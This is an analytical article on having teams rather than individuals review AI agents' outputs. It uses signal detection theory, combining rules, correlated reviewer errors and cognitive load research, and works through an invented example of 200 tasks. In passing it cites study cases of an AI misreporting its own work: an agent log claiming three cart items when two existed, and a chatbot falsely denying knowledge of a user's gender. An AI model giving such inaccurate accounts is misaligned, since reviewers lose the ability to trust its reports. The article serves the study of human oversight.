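# Team review of AI outputs in a shared interface: error detection and workload compared with individual review

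## What team review of AI outputs involves and how it is judged

In team review of AI outputs, several people check an AI system's work before anyone relies on it. An output is anything the system produces for review, such as an answer, a recommendation, a piece of code or a completed task. The reviewers often use a shared interface, a single tool where they all see the same outputs and can see some of each other's marks, comments or decisions. People who set up such a review want to know how many faulty outputs the team catches, how much time and effort this takes, and whether the same people would have done as well working separately.

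In a hypothetical case, three people at a software firm review 200 tasks completed over the weekend by an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out work in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Each result appears beside its trace, the record of the steps the agent took. The first reviewer gives task 41 a green tick and comments "looks fine". The second opens the task and sees the tick before she sees the result. The third notices that two colleagues have already opened it and moves on to task 42. The result for task 41 is wrong, and possibly only one of the three reviewers read it.

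Checking finished work is only part of what people do to keep an agent in hand. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found at least four kinds of oversight work: setting limits before the agent starts, planning with it, watching it run, and reviewing the result afterwards. Team review as discussed here is the reviewing afterwards. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and some had taken to treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. (Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, so this is a picture of heavy users in one large firm more than a survey of the trade.)

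Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that the organisation has to choose whether overseers work alone or in teams. They add that someone must explicitly allocate the tasks, which nobody had done in the invented Monday example.

### Four ways to arrange the work

The simplest arrangement is a lone reviewer who reads each output and decides.

Several reviewers can also check the outputs separately, without seeing each other's judgments. Their marks are then combined using a rule such as "send back whatever at least one person flagged" or "send back whatever most of them flagged". Psychologists call these reviewers a nominal group, meaning a group in name only.

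Team members may also review an output one after another, usually with the earlier marks visible. Seeing those marks can save the later reviewer time, but it can also bias their judgement.

Finally, reviewers can work together and influence each other before any verdict is settled. This makes them an interacting group, whether they sit in the same room or write in the same comment thread.

The same shared interface can hide everyone's marks until all have voted or show each mark as soon as someone makes it, so buying one does not settle which of these a team gets. The Monday team thought it was working together, but on number 41 its members worked in sequence, without the later checks.

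### Faults as signals among noise

Review is difficult because faulty outputs usually look correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people, each working alone, six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning that it broke a less obvious requirement or failed on an unusual input but still passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and repaired 28 of 71 silent defects, about 39%. They left in the other 43, and rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 when submitting 34 of these.

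Signal detection theory, which statisticians and psychologists developed in the 1950s, can describe such a task. Each output looks suspicious to the reviewer to some degree. Faulty outputs look more suspicious on average, but the ranges overlap, so some sound outputs look more suspicious than some faulty ones. The reviewer sets a threshold, usually without thinking about it, and flags whatever exceeds it. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed the theory as a framework for people who look for errors in AI outputs, arguing that oversight cannot be effective unless they detect those errors reliably.

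The theory uses the detection rate, which is the share of faulty outputs that a reviewer or team flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound outputs that they flag. Suppose that 20 of the 200 Monday outputs are faulty, and that a lone reviewer flags 60% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones, spending 6 minutes on each output.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
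| Faulty outputs | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound outputs | 9 | 171 | 180 |

The reviewer's sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two ranges of impressions:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 60% it is 0.253 and for 5% it is −1.645, so d′ is about 1.90. A reviewer with a d′ of zero does no better than chance, flagging sound outputs as often as faulty ones. The criterion c measures willingness to flag. It is minus one half of the sum of the same two z-scores, or about 0.70 in the example. It is positive when a reviewer is reluctant to flag and negative when a reviewer is hasty.

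A colleague who flags more freely might find 16 of the 20 faulty outputs and wrongly flag 26 of the 180 sound ones. Her d′ is also 1.90, so she is no better at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. She catches four more faults and raises 17 more false alarms because her threshold for flagging is lower (c is about 0.11). That trade may be well worthwhile if a missed fault has serious consequences. The detection rate alone would misleadingly make her seem the better reviewer. The share of correct verdicts is misleading too, because it makes her seem worse. It falls from 91.5% for the first reviewer to 85% for her, while a reviewer who flagged nothing would score 90%.

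This matters for judging teams because an interface's presentation can change the threshold without changing sensitivity. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked unaided, some received an AI recommendation in one of several formats, and some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation. Average accuracy and sensitivity (d′) did not differ significantly between the conditions, but the criterion (c) did. People who saw recommendations accepted a theme on less evidence than unaided people, a difference of 0.19 to 0.34 in c. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge did not protect them against the shift. The size of the effect does not carry over to reviewers, because the participants were lay people doing word puzzles and were looking for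 themes rather than faults. The experiment does show that the mix of errors can change while accuracy stays the same.

The arithmetic also works only if somebody knows which outputs are faulty. To judge unfairness, someone must first choose a standard of what is fair, as Langer and colleagues point out. Correctness can be hard to define even on simple tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that when people checked the work of a web-browsing agent, their idea of a correct result was often subjective and changed as the agent worked. Two team members may disagree about an output because one of them missed something, or because they want different things from it.

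Detection rates also depend on how hard the task is. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, success ranged from 8% on the hardest programming task to 75% on the easiest. A team may therefore have a higher detection rate than a lone reviewer only because it reviewed an easier batch of outputs.

### What changes when a machine has done the work first

A reviewer of AI outputs starts from a finished result and, often, the system's own account of how it produced that result. Automation bias is relying on that output instead of searching for information oneself. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the two errors it usually leads to. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automation did not report it. The silent defects described above make this error more likely, because the checks passed and no alarm went off. In a commission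 error, a person follows the automation when it is wrong, despite contrary information. The browser study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues includes a case close to a clear example of this. The agent's log listed three items added to a shopping cart, and a participant believed the log although the browser showed two.

Complacency, a related failing, is monitoring a system less closely than its actual reliability warrants, typically because it has done well so far and other work competes for attention. A small result from Dissanayake and colleagues is consistent with this. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, and over the whole experiment an earlier visible failure made no difference (participants caught 39% of silent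 defects before one and 40% after), so the idea that reviewers become less vigilant after a single correct result is tentative.

The standard review of both phenomena is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), which draws mostly on experiments in which people monitored automated systems or used decision aids, many of them in simulated cockpits. It reports that automation bias occurs in both novices and experts, that training or instructions do not prevent it, and that, based on experiments with crews, it affects teams as well as individuals. Although this evidence long predates today's AI agents, it casts doubt on the popular remedy of making people aware of the bias. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk systems and, as Laux and Ruschemeier note in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, obliges providers to enable awareness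 of automation bias. If instructions do not prevent the bias, awareness is a weak defence, and it is not obvious that adding colleagues who read the same persuasive trace would help more.

Over-reliance is measured as the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts. In the running example it is 8 out of 20, or 40%, which makes the detection rate 60%. The rate alone does not show why the reviewer accepted them. Among the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me*, beginners caught 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, which suggests that a good part of what looks like excessive trust is lack of skill. A second reviewer can help with that only if they know things about the subject that the first does not.

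### Two ways to count the effort

Workload, the demand that the review makes on people, also has two measures, of which person-hours is the easier. In the example, a lone reviewer who spends 6 minutes on each of 200 outputs needs 20 hours. Three people who each read every output need 60 person-hours, whether they sit apart or together. If they split the list, the total is 20 again, but each output has only one reader, so they are working as individual reviewers who share a screen. Any time the team spends talking adds to its total.

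The other measure is the mental effort people report. Researchers commonly use either a nine-point scale, on which people rate a task from "very, very low" to "very, very high" mental effort, or the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire originally developed for aviation. On the NASA-TLX, people separately rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think the task went.

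Review time and mental effort can differ. An hour spent looking for a subtle fault in unfamiliar code takes more effort than an hour spent checking routine summaries. A shared tool could shorten each person's list but make every item more tiring, since reviewers would also have to read and answer colleagues' comments. Measuring only time can also make a tool look more successful than it is. In the last of their three studies, with 12 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new display for the agent's trace. People found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent had been right.

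Self-reports can be a poor way to compare different people. Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work. Someone who spent longer than usual on a task tended to give a higher rating, but people who generally rated themselves as thorough did not check more than others. Ratings of effort probably behave the same way, though this experiment did not test it. If they do, it is better to have the same people review both alone and in teams, because ratings from separate groups will reveal little about who worked harder.

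Activity logs are a poor measure of review quality because careful reading leaves few traces in them. Participants who repaired a silent defect had spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. A team lead who counts clicks and comments in the shared tool may therefore reward the wrong reviewers.

### What to compare a team with

Even if the three Monday reviewers, working together, find more faults than the lone reviewer's 12, that would prove very little about teamwork. Three people can put in more hours than one, and even two people who never communicate will usually find more between them than either would alone, because they miss somewhat different things. The question for the shared interface is whether seeing and discussing each other's marks helps reviewers find more than the same number of people would find working separately.

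The fair comparison for a team is a nominal group of the same size: for a team of three, three people of similar skill who review the same outputs separately, with a rule for combining their flags. Combining separate judgements can raise accuracy without any discussion. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, the researchers formed synthetic committees from people's separate judgements and let the majority decide. Without AI assistance, individual accuracy was 0.678 and committee accuracy was 0.705; committee accuracy would have been 0.756 if the members' errors had been independent. A real team that reached 0.705 on the same cases would look better than its average member, but its discussions would have added nothing to what a majority vote achieves.

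An interacting group can also do worse than a nominal group of the same size. If the Monday reviewers had worked separately, three people would have had to read number 41.

A fair test must also account for the combining rule and the hours spent. The combining rule sets the nominal group's threshold. Flagging whatever any member flags raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, while a majority rule produces fewer flags. A team that lets its most suspicious member decide will find more faults with no gain in sensitivity, like the freely flagging colleague above. The test therefore needs to report both rates, or d′, for the team and for the nominal group. If the team used 60 person-hours, it should also be compared with one careful person given 60 hours. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 on those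 they got wrong. Some of the extra time went into repairing the defect, so the gap overstates how much slower reading would help.

No published experiment seems to have compared team and individual review of current AI agents' outputs while measuring both errors and workload. The agent studies described above all tested people working individually. The evidence on groups comes from older research on monitoring automation, making decisions in groups, learning together and having two doctors read the same scan. Each of these tasks differs from reviewing Monday's list of 200 in ways that can change the result.

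## How many more errors a second reviewer can find

In the invented Monday example, 20 of the 200 outputs are faulty and a lone reviewer finds 12 of them, or 60%. Suppose a second person of equal skill reads the same 200 outputs separately. If his misses are unrelated to hers, he will find 60% of the 8 faults she missed, or 4.8 on average. Together they then find an average of 16.8 of the 20 faults, or 84%.

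The general formula comes from counting misses. When each of n reviewers independently detects a fault with probability p, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. If one flag is enough to send an output back, the team's detection rate is

1 − (1 − p)^n

False alarms add up in the same way. Each reviewer wrongly flags 5% of the 180 sound outputs, so the pair wrongly flags 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, and false alarms rise from 9 to about 17.6. The pair still tells faulty outputs from sound ones better than one person does, with a d′ of about 2.29 against 1.90. The colleague described earlier, who flagged outputs freely, found almost as many faults on her own but raised 26 false alarms.

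If two reviewers work independently and each catches a fault with probability p, the second adds p(1 − p), the share of faults that the first misses and the second catches. This gain is largest when each reviewer catches half the faults. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 8% of programmers succeeded on the hardest task and 75% on the easiest, so a second independent programmer would add about 7 percentage points on the hardest task and 19 on the easiest. A second person therefore helps less with very subtle faults than with fairly easy ones.

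### How many flags should count

The pair reaches 84% only because a single flag is enough. If both people must flag an output before it goes back, they detect 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, of the faults. If three people review and the majority decides, they detect 64.8%, because all three flag 21.6% of the faults and exactly two flag another 43.2%. These figures assume that the reviewers are independent.

| Rule | Faults found (of 20) | False alarms (of 180) | d′ | Person-hours |
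|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone reviewer | 12.0 | 9.0 | 1.90 | 20 |
| Pair, one flag is enough | 16.8 | 17.6 | 2.29 | 40 |
| Pair, both must flag | 7.2 | 0.5 | 2.45 | 40 |
| Three people, one flag is enough | 18.7 | 25.7 | 2.59 | 60 |
| Three people, majority decides | 13.0 | 1.3 | 2.82 | 60 |

The choice of rule should depend on how much harm each kind of error does, not on d′ alone. Requiring both flags gives a pair a higher d′ than acting on one, but the pair then finds fewer faults than a single reviewer would. Compared with a single reviewer, a pair that acts on any flag finds 4.8 more faults and raises about 8.6 more false alarms, while a pair that requires two flags finds 4.8 fewer faults and raises about 8.6 fewer false alarms. Leaving reviewers' time aside, acting on one flag is the better rule for a pair whenever a missed fault is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a false alarm.

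For most software, that test is easy to pass. A false alarm on a change to a payment system might take up ten minutes of a colleague's time, while a missed fault could take up days. Requiring both flags makes sense when acting on a flag has a large downside, such as losing hours of good work, and a missed fault will come to light later without doing much harm.

A majority vote of three reviewers finds only one more fault than the lone reviewer and takes 40 extra person-hours. Its main benefit is fewer false alarms. It can also catch fewer faults than one reviewer would, if each reviewer is more likely to miss a fault than to catch it. The programmers in the same coding experiment caught 39% of the silent defects. Three independent reviewers with that detection rate would catch about 34% by majority vote, while two of them would catch 63% if a flag from either were enough.

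A team can set its own quorum, the share of reviewers who must flag an output, instead of acting on one flag or requiring half. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* also tested a quorum rule with radiologists reading mammograms. To improve both rates, the quorum has to be above the readers' average false alarm rate and below their average detection rate. The researchers set it halfway between the two, using half of the mammograms to find the threshold and the other half to test it. In the Monday example the halfway point is 32.5%, so a team of ten would send back any output that at least four reviewers flagged. Hardly any firm will put ten people on every output, but a team that knows its own two rates has no reason to default to a simple majority.

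Most of the evidence that such rules work on real judgements comes from medicine and forensics, where researchers form nominal groups by combining the judgements of people who assessed the same cases alone. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that pooling more readings of spine X-rays raised the detection rate and lowered the false alarm rate. In *Collective intelligence in fingerprint analysis*, larger groups of professional examiners, deciding by majority, recognised more of the matching prints.

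In the spine study, groups beat their best member when the members were about equally good, but did worse than that member when skill varied too much. *Making better decisions in groups* recommends that a lead who knows who is reliable give that person's vote more weight. When one flag is enough, a weak second reviewer cannot lower the detection rate, but adds few detections for the number of false alarms. Someone who catches 30% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound outputs would add 2.4 faults to the first reviewer's 12, along with 8.6 false alarms, the same number as a colleague who catches twice as many faults.

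### Reviewers who miss the same faults

All these figures assume that one reviewer's misses are unrelated to another's, which is rarely true. Let q be the miss rate (40% in the example) and r the correlation between two reviewers' misses, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that they miss exactly the same faults. The probability that both miss a fault is

q² + r·q(1 − q)

The first term is the rate at which both reviewers would miss a fault if their misses were independent, and the second is the increase due to overlap. At r = 0.5, both reviewers miss 28% of the faults instead of 16%, so the pair finds 14.4 of the 20. The second reviewer finds 2.4 additional faults instead of 4.8, and in general this contribution is proportional to 1 − r. If false alarms overlap to the same degree, the pair raises about 13 instead of 17.6, but its d′ is about 2.03, not much above the lone reviewer's 1.90.

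Two reviewers' misses can be correlated even when neither influences the other or makes less effort, because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose each reviewer catches 90% of 10 plain faults and 30% of 10 subtle ones. The average is still 60%. The pair finds 9.9 of the plain faults and 5.1 of the subtle ones, for a total of 15, the same as the formula gives for a correlation of about 0.38.

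Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, provide evidence of this in ten datasets that include medical images, deepfakes and online reviews. They paired people's unaided judgements with an AI system's and let a second person break ties. When the AI was right and the first person wrong, the second person chose the right answer in 71% of cases. When the AI was wrong and the first person right, the second chose the right answer in only 47%. None of these people had seen the AI's answer, so it cannot have persuaded them. The cases that the AI got wrong were apparently harder for people too. That is discouraging for anyone reviewing AI outputs, since the faulty ones are by definition the cases that the AI got wrong. (The systems in these datasets were mostly classifiers, though, and agents may fail in ways that people spot more easily.)

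Similar training may make reviewers' errors overlap more. In *Tool and Trainer?*, the lung-scan experiment, majority votes among three trainees who had worked without AI achieved about a third of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed. Other trainees had learned from cases annotated by an AI system and then read the test scans unaided. They were individually more accurate (71% against 68%), but their majority votes achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. The difference in gains is small, but it fits the idea that people who learn from the same annotated examples make some of the same errors.

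Reviewers of AI outputs also all see the same, often persuasive, material. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this situation. In the study, 416 people separately judged items from eight sets of safety-related tasks, such as deciding whether a chatbot's message was deceptive, and the most common answer among three people was taken as the group's verdict. Groups without help were right on 36.7% of the items that the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, compared with 20.6% for groups whose members saw the model's candidate answers with short rationales. A second form of assistance, using Gemini 3 Flash, led to a similar drop.

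Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the assisted groups' gains on items that the model got right roughly offset their losses on items it got wrong. Assisted groups also recognised 81% or 85% of the unsafe plans for a household robot, depending on the form of assistance, compared with 90% without assistance. The researchers recruited people for each condition in separate studies and could not confirm random assignment, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

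One of their cases shows how the combination rule matters when an AI has swayed several reviewers at once. A user had asked a chatbot which statement about eating disorders applied to the user's demographic group. The chatbot chose an answer that presumed the user was male, and then claimed to have no information about the user's gender. All three unaided people called this deceptive. Of the three who saw Claude's suggestions, two called it honest. A majority vote would have let the message through, and a rule that acts on any flag would have caught it. (The researchers chose the case from those where assistance made the most difference, so it is an extreme one.)

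An AI system can also shift everyone's threshold in the same direction, as Benk and Miller's word puzzles suggested. In *Effective but untrustworthy*, Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa (2025) asked 512 people whether dark tiles covered more than half of an image. A fictional AI that answered "yes" far too readily made people more likely to say "yes", and their accuracy on the hard images fell from about 65% to 51%. The participants worked alone and the researchers computed no group verdicts, but combining reviewers' judgments will not cancel out an error that pushes them all the same way.

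AI assistance does not always have this effect. Trainees in the lung-scan experiment who had AI help while reading the test scans made fewer shared errors, and taking their majority vote gave about three quarters of the improvement expected if their errors had been independent. They overruled the AI on two thirds of the scans it got wrong, probably because they could still see the scan and check the AI's estimate against it, and because they were offered prize money. A reviewer who reads only an agent's summary of its own work has nothing comparable to check the summary against.

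Nobody seems to have measured r for two people reviewing the same agent's work. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, though a reasonable one. On the robot tasks, Shi and colleagues found that single unaided raters were right 82.9% of the time and groups of three 84.7%, where independent errors would have given about 92%. If the whole shortfall comes from some items being harder than others, the correlation between two raters' errors works out at nearly 0.5. The same calculation for the unaided lung-scan trainees gives about 0.3. (It assumes that difficulty follows a beta distribution, a standard curve for proportions, and it lumps misses and false alarms together. Only 11 people supplied the unaided robot ratings, so that estimate is rough.)

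A second AI model would probably be a less independent checker than a person. Across the tasks that Shi and colleagues used, the correlation between the two models' results was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between a model and a group of people. Spiro (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 among the forecasting errors of three language models in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Forecasting errors overstate the problem somewhat, because subtracting the same outcome from each forecast makes any two forecasters' errors correlate to some extent.

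### How much less effort cancels the gain

A second reviewer may also change how hard the first one works. Whether people really slacken when a colleague is checking the same output is a separate matter, but it is easy to calculate how much slackening would wipe out the gain. A pair that acts on any flag does no better than one fully attentive person when each member's detection rate has fallen to

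1 − √(1 − p)

In the example this is about 37%, down from 60%. Two people who each catch 37% of the faults will together find 12, as many as one of them would have found alone.

Correlated misses narrow this margin. At r = 0.5, the gain disappears once each person's detection rate falls to about 48%. A reviewer's rate falls that far if he approves one output in five without reading it because a colleague has already ticked it, even if he reads the rest as well as before.

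### What each extra fault costs

The first reviewer in the example spends 20 hours and finds 12 faults, or about 1.7 hours per fault. The second also spends 20 hours, but she has already found many of the faults he flags. If their misses are independent, he finds 4.8 new faults, at about 4.2 hours each. If their misses are correlated at r = 0.5, he finds 2.4, at about 8.3 hours each. A third independent reviewer would find only 1.9 new faults, at more than 10 hours each.

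The general formula for the price of each fault that the second reviewer adds is

hours for one full reading ÷ [number of faults × p(1 − p)(1 − r)]

The extra false alarms also take time to clear. If each takes half an hour, the 8.6 that an independent second reviewer adds will take another 4.3 hours, which raises the time spent per fault from 4.2 to about 5.1 hours. At r = 0.5, even before that extra work, a second reading of the whole list is worthwhile only if a missed fault would lose the firm more than a full working day.

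The time needed to find each extra fault also depends heavily on how many outputs are faulty. If only 5 of the 200 were faulty, the second reviewer would still need 20 hours to read them all. Each extra fault would then take nearly 17 hours to find if the two reviewers' misses were independent, and about 33 hours if they were correlated at r = 0.5.

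## What working together costs in attention and time

The hours per fault in the Monday example cover only reading and clearing false alarms, because its two reviewers never communicate. People who share an interface usually read each other's comments, ask what a flag means, wait for a reply and sort out who is looking at what. The time and effort this takes are transaction costs, a term from economics for the costs of a trade beyond the price, such as those of finding a supplier or negotiating a contract.

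Talking might also make the review easier, if two people can keep track of more than one person can. Psychologists who study learning have a theory about when this benefit outweighs the attention and time that talking takes, and several experiments have tested it, with mixed results.

### Two kinds of mental load

Cognitive load theory starts from the limits of working memory, which holds the information a person is currently using. Working memory can hold only a few new items, and only briefly. Long-term memory has no such narrow limit, and someone who knows a subject well can recall a familiar pattern from it as a single item.

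Cognitive load theory divides the load on working memory into two parts. Intrinsic load comes from the material and depends on how many elements a person has to consider together. Extraneous load comes from how the material or the work is organised, such as a confusing layout. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* (Kirschner, Sweller and colleagues, 2018) illustrates intrinsic load with French vocabulary. Learning 50 words takes a long time, but the load at any moment is light, because a learner doesn't need the word for dog to learn the word for cat. Writing a short sentence with a few of those words imposes a heavier load, because the writer has to make the articles, genders and verb all agree.

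By this definition, the Monday list of 200 outputs is long but not complex, provided that each output can be checked without the others. The complexity is within individual outputs. Suppose an agent treats prices as including tax in step 3 of its trace, converts them to another currency in step 12 and reports a profit margin in step 40. A reviewer has to connect all three steps to see that the margin is wrong. An accountant who has often seen this mistake may recognise it as one familiar pattern, so the trace puts less load on her.

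A long list is therefore a reason to divide the outputs among people, not to have them review each one together.

### When a group should gain

Kirschner and colleagues extended the theory to groups. In their account, members can divide the elements of a problem among themselves, which gives the group a collective working memory larger than any one member's. But they also have to communicate and coordinate, which uses some of the added capacity.

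An example with invented numbers shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose a reviewer can keep six linked facts in mind, and coordinating with a colleague takes as much memory as two facts. One person can easily review an output with four linked facts. If two people share it, each carries two facts plus the coordination, which is the same load as working alone, and the review takes twice the labour. An output with eight linked facts is too much for one person, but two people can manage it because each carries four facts plus the coordination, which adds up to the limit of six. With twelve linked facts, each would carry the equivalent of eight, so the pair is overloaded too.

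In general, if an output has L linked facts, n people share them equally and coordination takes up T, each person carries

L/n + T

This is less than L only when T is smaller than L(1 − 1/n), or half of L for a pair. Groups should therefore do worse than individuals on simple tasks and better on complex ones, until the group is overloaded too.

The derivation assumes that T stays the same as the task becomes more complex. There is some reason to doubt this, because closely linked facts are hard to divide between reviewers. If one reviewer tracks the tax assumption and the other tracks the final margin, neither can see the fault until one tells the other, and they have more to tell each other as the number of links grows. The prediction holds only if the effort of communicating grows more slowly than the benefit of sharing the work.

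According to the 2018 paper, coordination should also take less effort when roles are clear and team members have worked together on similar tasks, and more when teams are larger or knowledge is uneven. A second reviewer with a different background is less likely to miss the same faults, but by this account also takes more effort to talk to. Having the two review separately and speak only when necessary would keep most of the benefit with less effort.

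### Mixed results from experiments

In *Task complexity as a driver for collaborative learning efficiency*, Kirschner, Paas and Kirschner (2011) tested the prediction on 83 people learning biology alone or in groups. As predicted, group members learned more efficiently from the complex tasks, while those who studied alone learned more efficiently from the simple ones.

Efficiency has a special meaning in this research. Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, who adopted the same measure for a later experiment, give the formula as

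E = (P − R) / √2

where P is a person's performance and R is the mental effort they report, each expressed in standard deviations from the average. A group can score well on E because its members performed better or because they found the work less demanding. R is also the effort of one person. Three people who each rate their effort at 5 count the same as one person who rates it at 5, although an employer would be paying for three.

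The ratings may partly reflect what people expect of group work. In *Superiority of collaborative learning with complex tasks* (Kirschner, Paas and Kirschner, 2011), learners about to solve a complex problem together expected to invest less effort than learners about to work alone. They gave these estimates before they could have shared any of the memory work. A low rating after group work could therefore come partly from reassurance, or from a plan to let the others do more.

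Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021), in *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, measured time and scored solutions objectively instead of using ratings. Participants assigned students to rooms to maximize the students' overall satisfaction while obeying rules such as keeping two particular students apart. A simple problem had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers compared 196 groups of three, whose members could chat by text and all move students at the same time, with 234 people working alone. They also put the people working alone into nominal groups, which were threes that never worked together, and picked from each either a random member or the one with the best record in an earlier round.

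On the simplest problems, groups scored fewer points per minute than the best individuals. On the most complex, they scored more points per minute than even the most efficient member of a nominal group. Groups kept searching for longer after finding their best solution and took longer to agree that they were finished. These delays were about the same at every level of complexity, but the time groups saved by reaching their best solution sooner grew with complexity. These results fit the theory well, including its doubtful assumption that the burden of coordination stays roughly constant.

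But these minutes are elapsed time. On the most complex problems people took about six minutes on average, so a group of three that finished in six minutes used 18 person-minutes. A manager who knew the earlier scores could have given the problem to the best person and left the other two free. The group's advantage in efficiency would matter to a firm that needs a verdict on one urgent release, but not to one that wants to review 200 outputs in as few person-hours as possible.

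The groups' solutions were also less impressive than their speed. Groups did better than a randomly chosen individual but slightly worse than the highest-scoring member of a nominal group. They failed to submit the best solution they had found about 14% of the time, compared with about 6% for the highest-scoring individuals. The equivalent in a review would be a team that passes an output after one member has spotted the fault.

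Results from one kind of puzzle are a narrow basis for advice about reviewing. *The Task Space* tested 1,231 people, working alone or in groups of three or six, on 20 different tasks at three levels of complexity. Groups beat a random member of a nominal group in 93% of the conditions, but beat the best member in only 26%. In the room assignment task, small groups again had a greater advantage as complexity increased. In a game of hitting moles as they popped up, groups fell further behind as the game became harder. Complexity alone therefore does not determine whether a group will help.

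Other features of the tasks predicted the results better. Groups tended to do well when an answer was clearly right once somebody had proposed it, as with unscrambling a word, and badly when people could not be sure, as with a moral dilemma. They also did better on tasks they could divide into parts. These features may not be the cause, because the researchers chose tasks that already differed in these ways and did not vary each feature separately. Reviewers can easily agree that a total is wrong, but one person can point that out in a comment without a meeting. They are more likely to want to discuss whether a summary is misleading, which is closer to the tasks on which groups had trouble.

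Beating its best member would be too low a standard for a review team. In the Monday example, three independent reviewers each find 12 of the 20 faults, and their combined reviews find 18.7 if one flag is enough. A team that talked and found 15 would beat its best member by 25% but still find almost four fewer faults than the same people working apart. *The Task Space* reports a similar gap for a task in which people thought up ways of grouping foods. Groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual, but they would have needed three or six times as many, depending on group size, to match every member working at that individual's level.

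### A reversal over video

The experiment by Nederhand and colleagues is the closest of these to a remote review meeting, and its result was the opposite of what the theory predicted. Eighty-five people, mostly students, worked on room-assignment problems alone or in groups of three over Microsoft Teams, with cameras and microphones on. One member of each group shared the screen and gave the group's answer.

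| | Score alone | Score in groups | Reported effort alone (1 to 9) | Reported effort in groups (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple problems | 0.94 | 1.00 | 3.11 | 3.34 |
| Complex problems | 0.94 | 0.90 | 5.02 | 4.62 |

Groups did better than individuals on the simple problems, where the theory predicts they will do worse. On the complex problems groups scored lower, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.052). Reported effort did not differ significantly between groups and individuals at either level of complexity.

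Each group condition had only 21 people, in seven groups of three. The analysis treated the 21 people as independent, but each group agreed on one answer, so each condition had only seven separate scores. A rough recalculation from the published averages and spreads puts the difference on the complex problems at about one standard error, which is well within what chance would produce. This result is too weak to show that video meetings harm complex work.

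The advantage on simple problems is better supported, because every group got full marks. But it is weaker evidence for collaboration than it seems, because the study compared groups of three with individuals. If scores follow a bell curve and people working alone average 0.94, the best of three would score about 0.98. Most of the gap between 0.94 and 1.00 could therefore come from having three people try, even if they never spoke. The researchers list the lack of nominal groups as a limitation. They also did not measure how long the problems took, so the perfect scores may have come from slower work.

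Differences in the set-up may explain why the two room-assignment experiments disagree. The complex problems in the Teams experiment had eight students, six rooms and eight rules, which made them much easier than the hardest ones Almaatouq and colleagues used. People rated them at only about 5 out of 9 for effort, so perhaps nobody's working memory was full. Group members in the earlier experiment could also all work on the solution at once, which isn't possible when sharing a single screen. According to the 2018 theory paper, communication should take less effort the more closely it resembles talking face to face. The two experiments, one using text chat and the other video, don't support that idea, but they differed in so many other ways that they hardly refute it.

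The effort ratings deserve more attention than the disputed scores. People in groups reported about as much effort as people working alone. A heavy coordination load should have raised their ratings, and a large benefit from sharing memory should have lowered them. The two effects may have cancelled out, as the researchers suggest. The questionnaire may also have missed the effort of coordinating, since its sample question on extraneous load is about unclear instructions, not difficulty working with colleagues. Because each group had three people, it put roughly three times as much total effort into each answer.

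### People need to know enough to help

Kirschner and colleagues (2018) argue that people who lack knowledge of the subject have the most to gain from collaboration, because their working memories fill up fastest. Wang, Li and Liu (2026), in *Boundary conditions of collaborative learning using worked-examples*, found something different among 134 fifth-grade pupils in China. The children studied the areas of triangles, parallelograms and trapezoids using worked examples, which show a problem with its steps and solution. Beforehand, half had spent 20 minutes on preparation that included solved problems, and the other half had only seen where the formulas came from.

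Well-prepared children who studied complex material in small groups later scored 55% on similar problems, compared with 45% for those who studied it alone. Less prepared children scored 31% after group study and 27% after studying alone, a difference too small to be reliable. Neither set of children did significantly better in groups on simple material, and studying together made no significant difference on problems that required them to apply the method in a new way.

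Reviewers with twenty minutes of preparation are not experts, so the results do not contradict the idea that experts gain little from working together. The results do suggest that reviewers need some minimum knowledge to benefit from it. For example, two reviewers who cannot follow an agent's database queries will probably not work them out through discussion.

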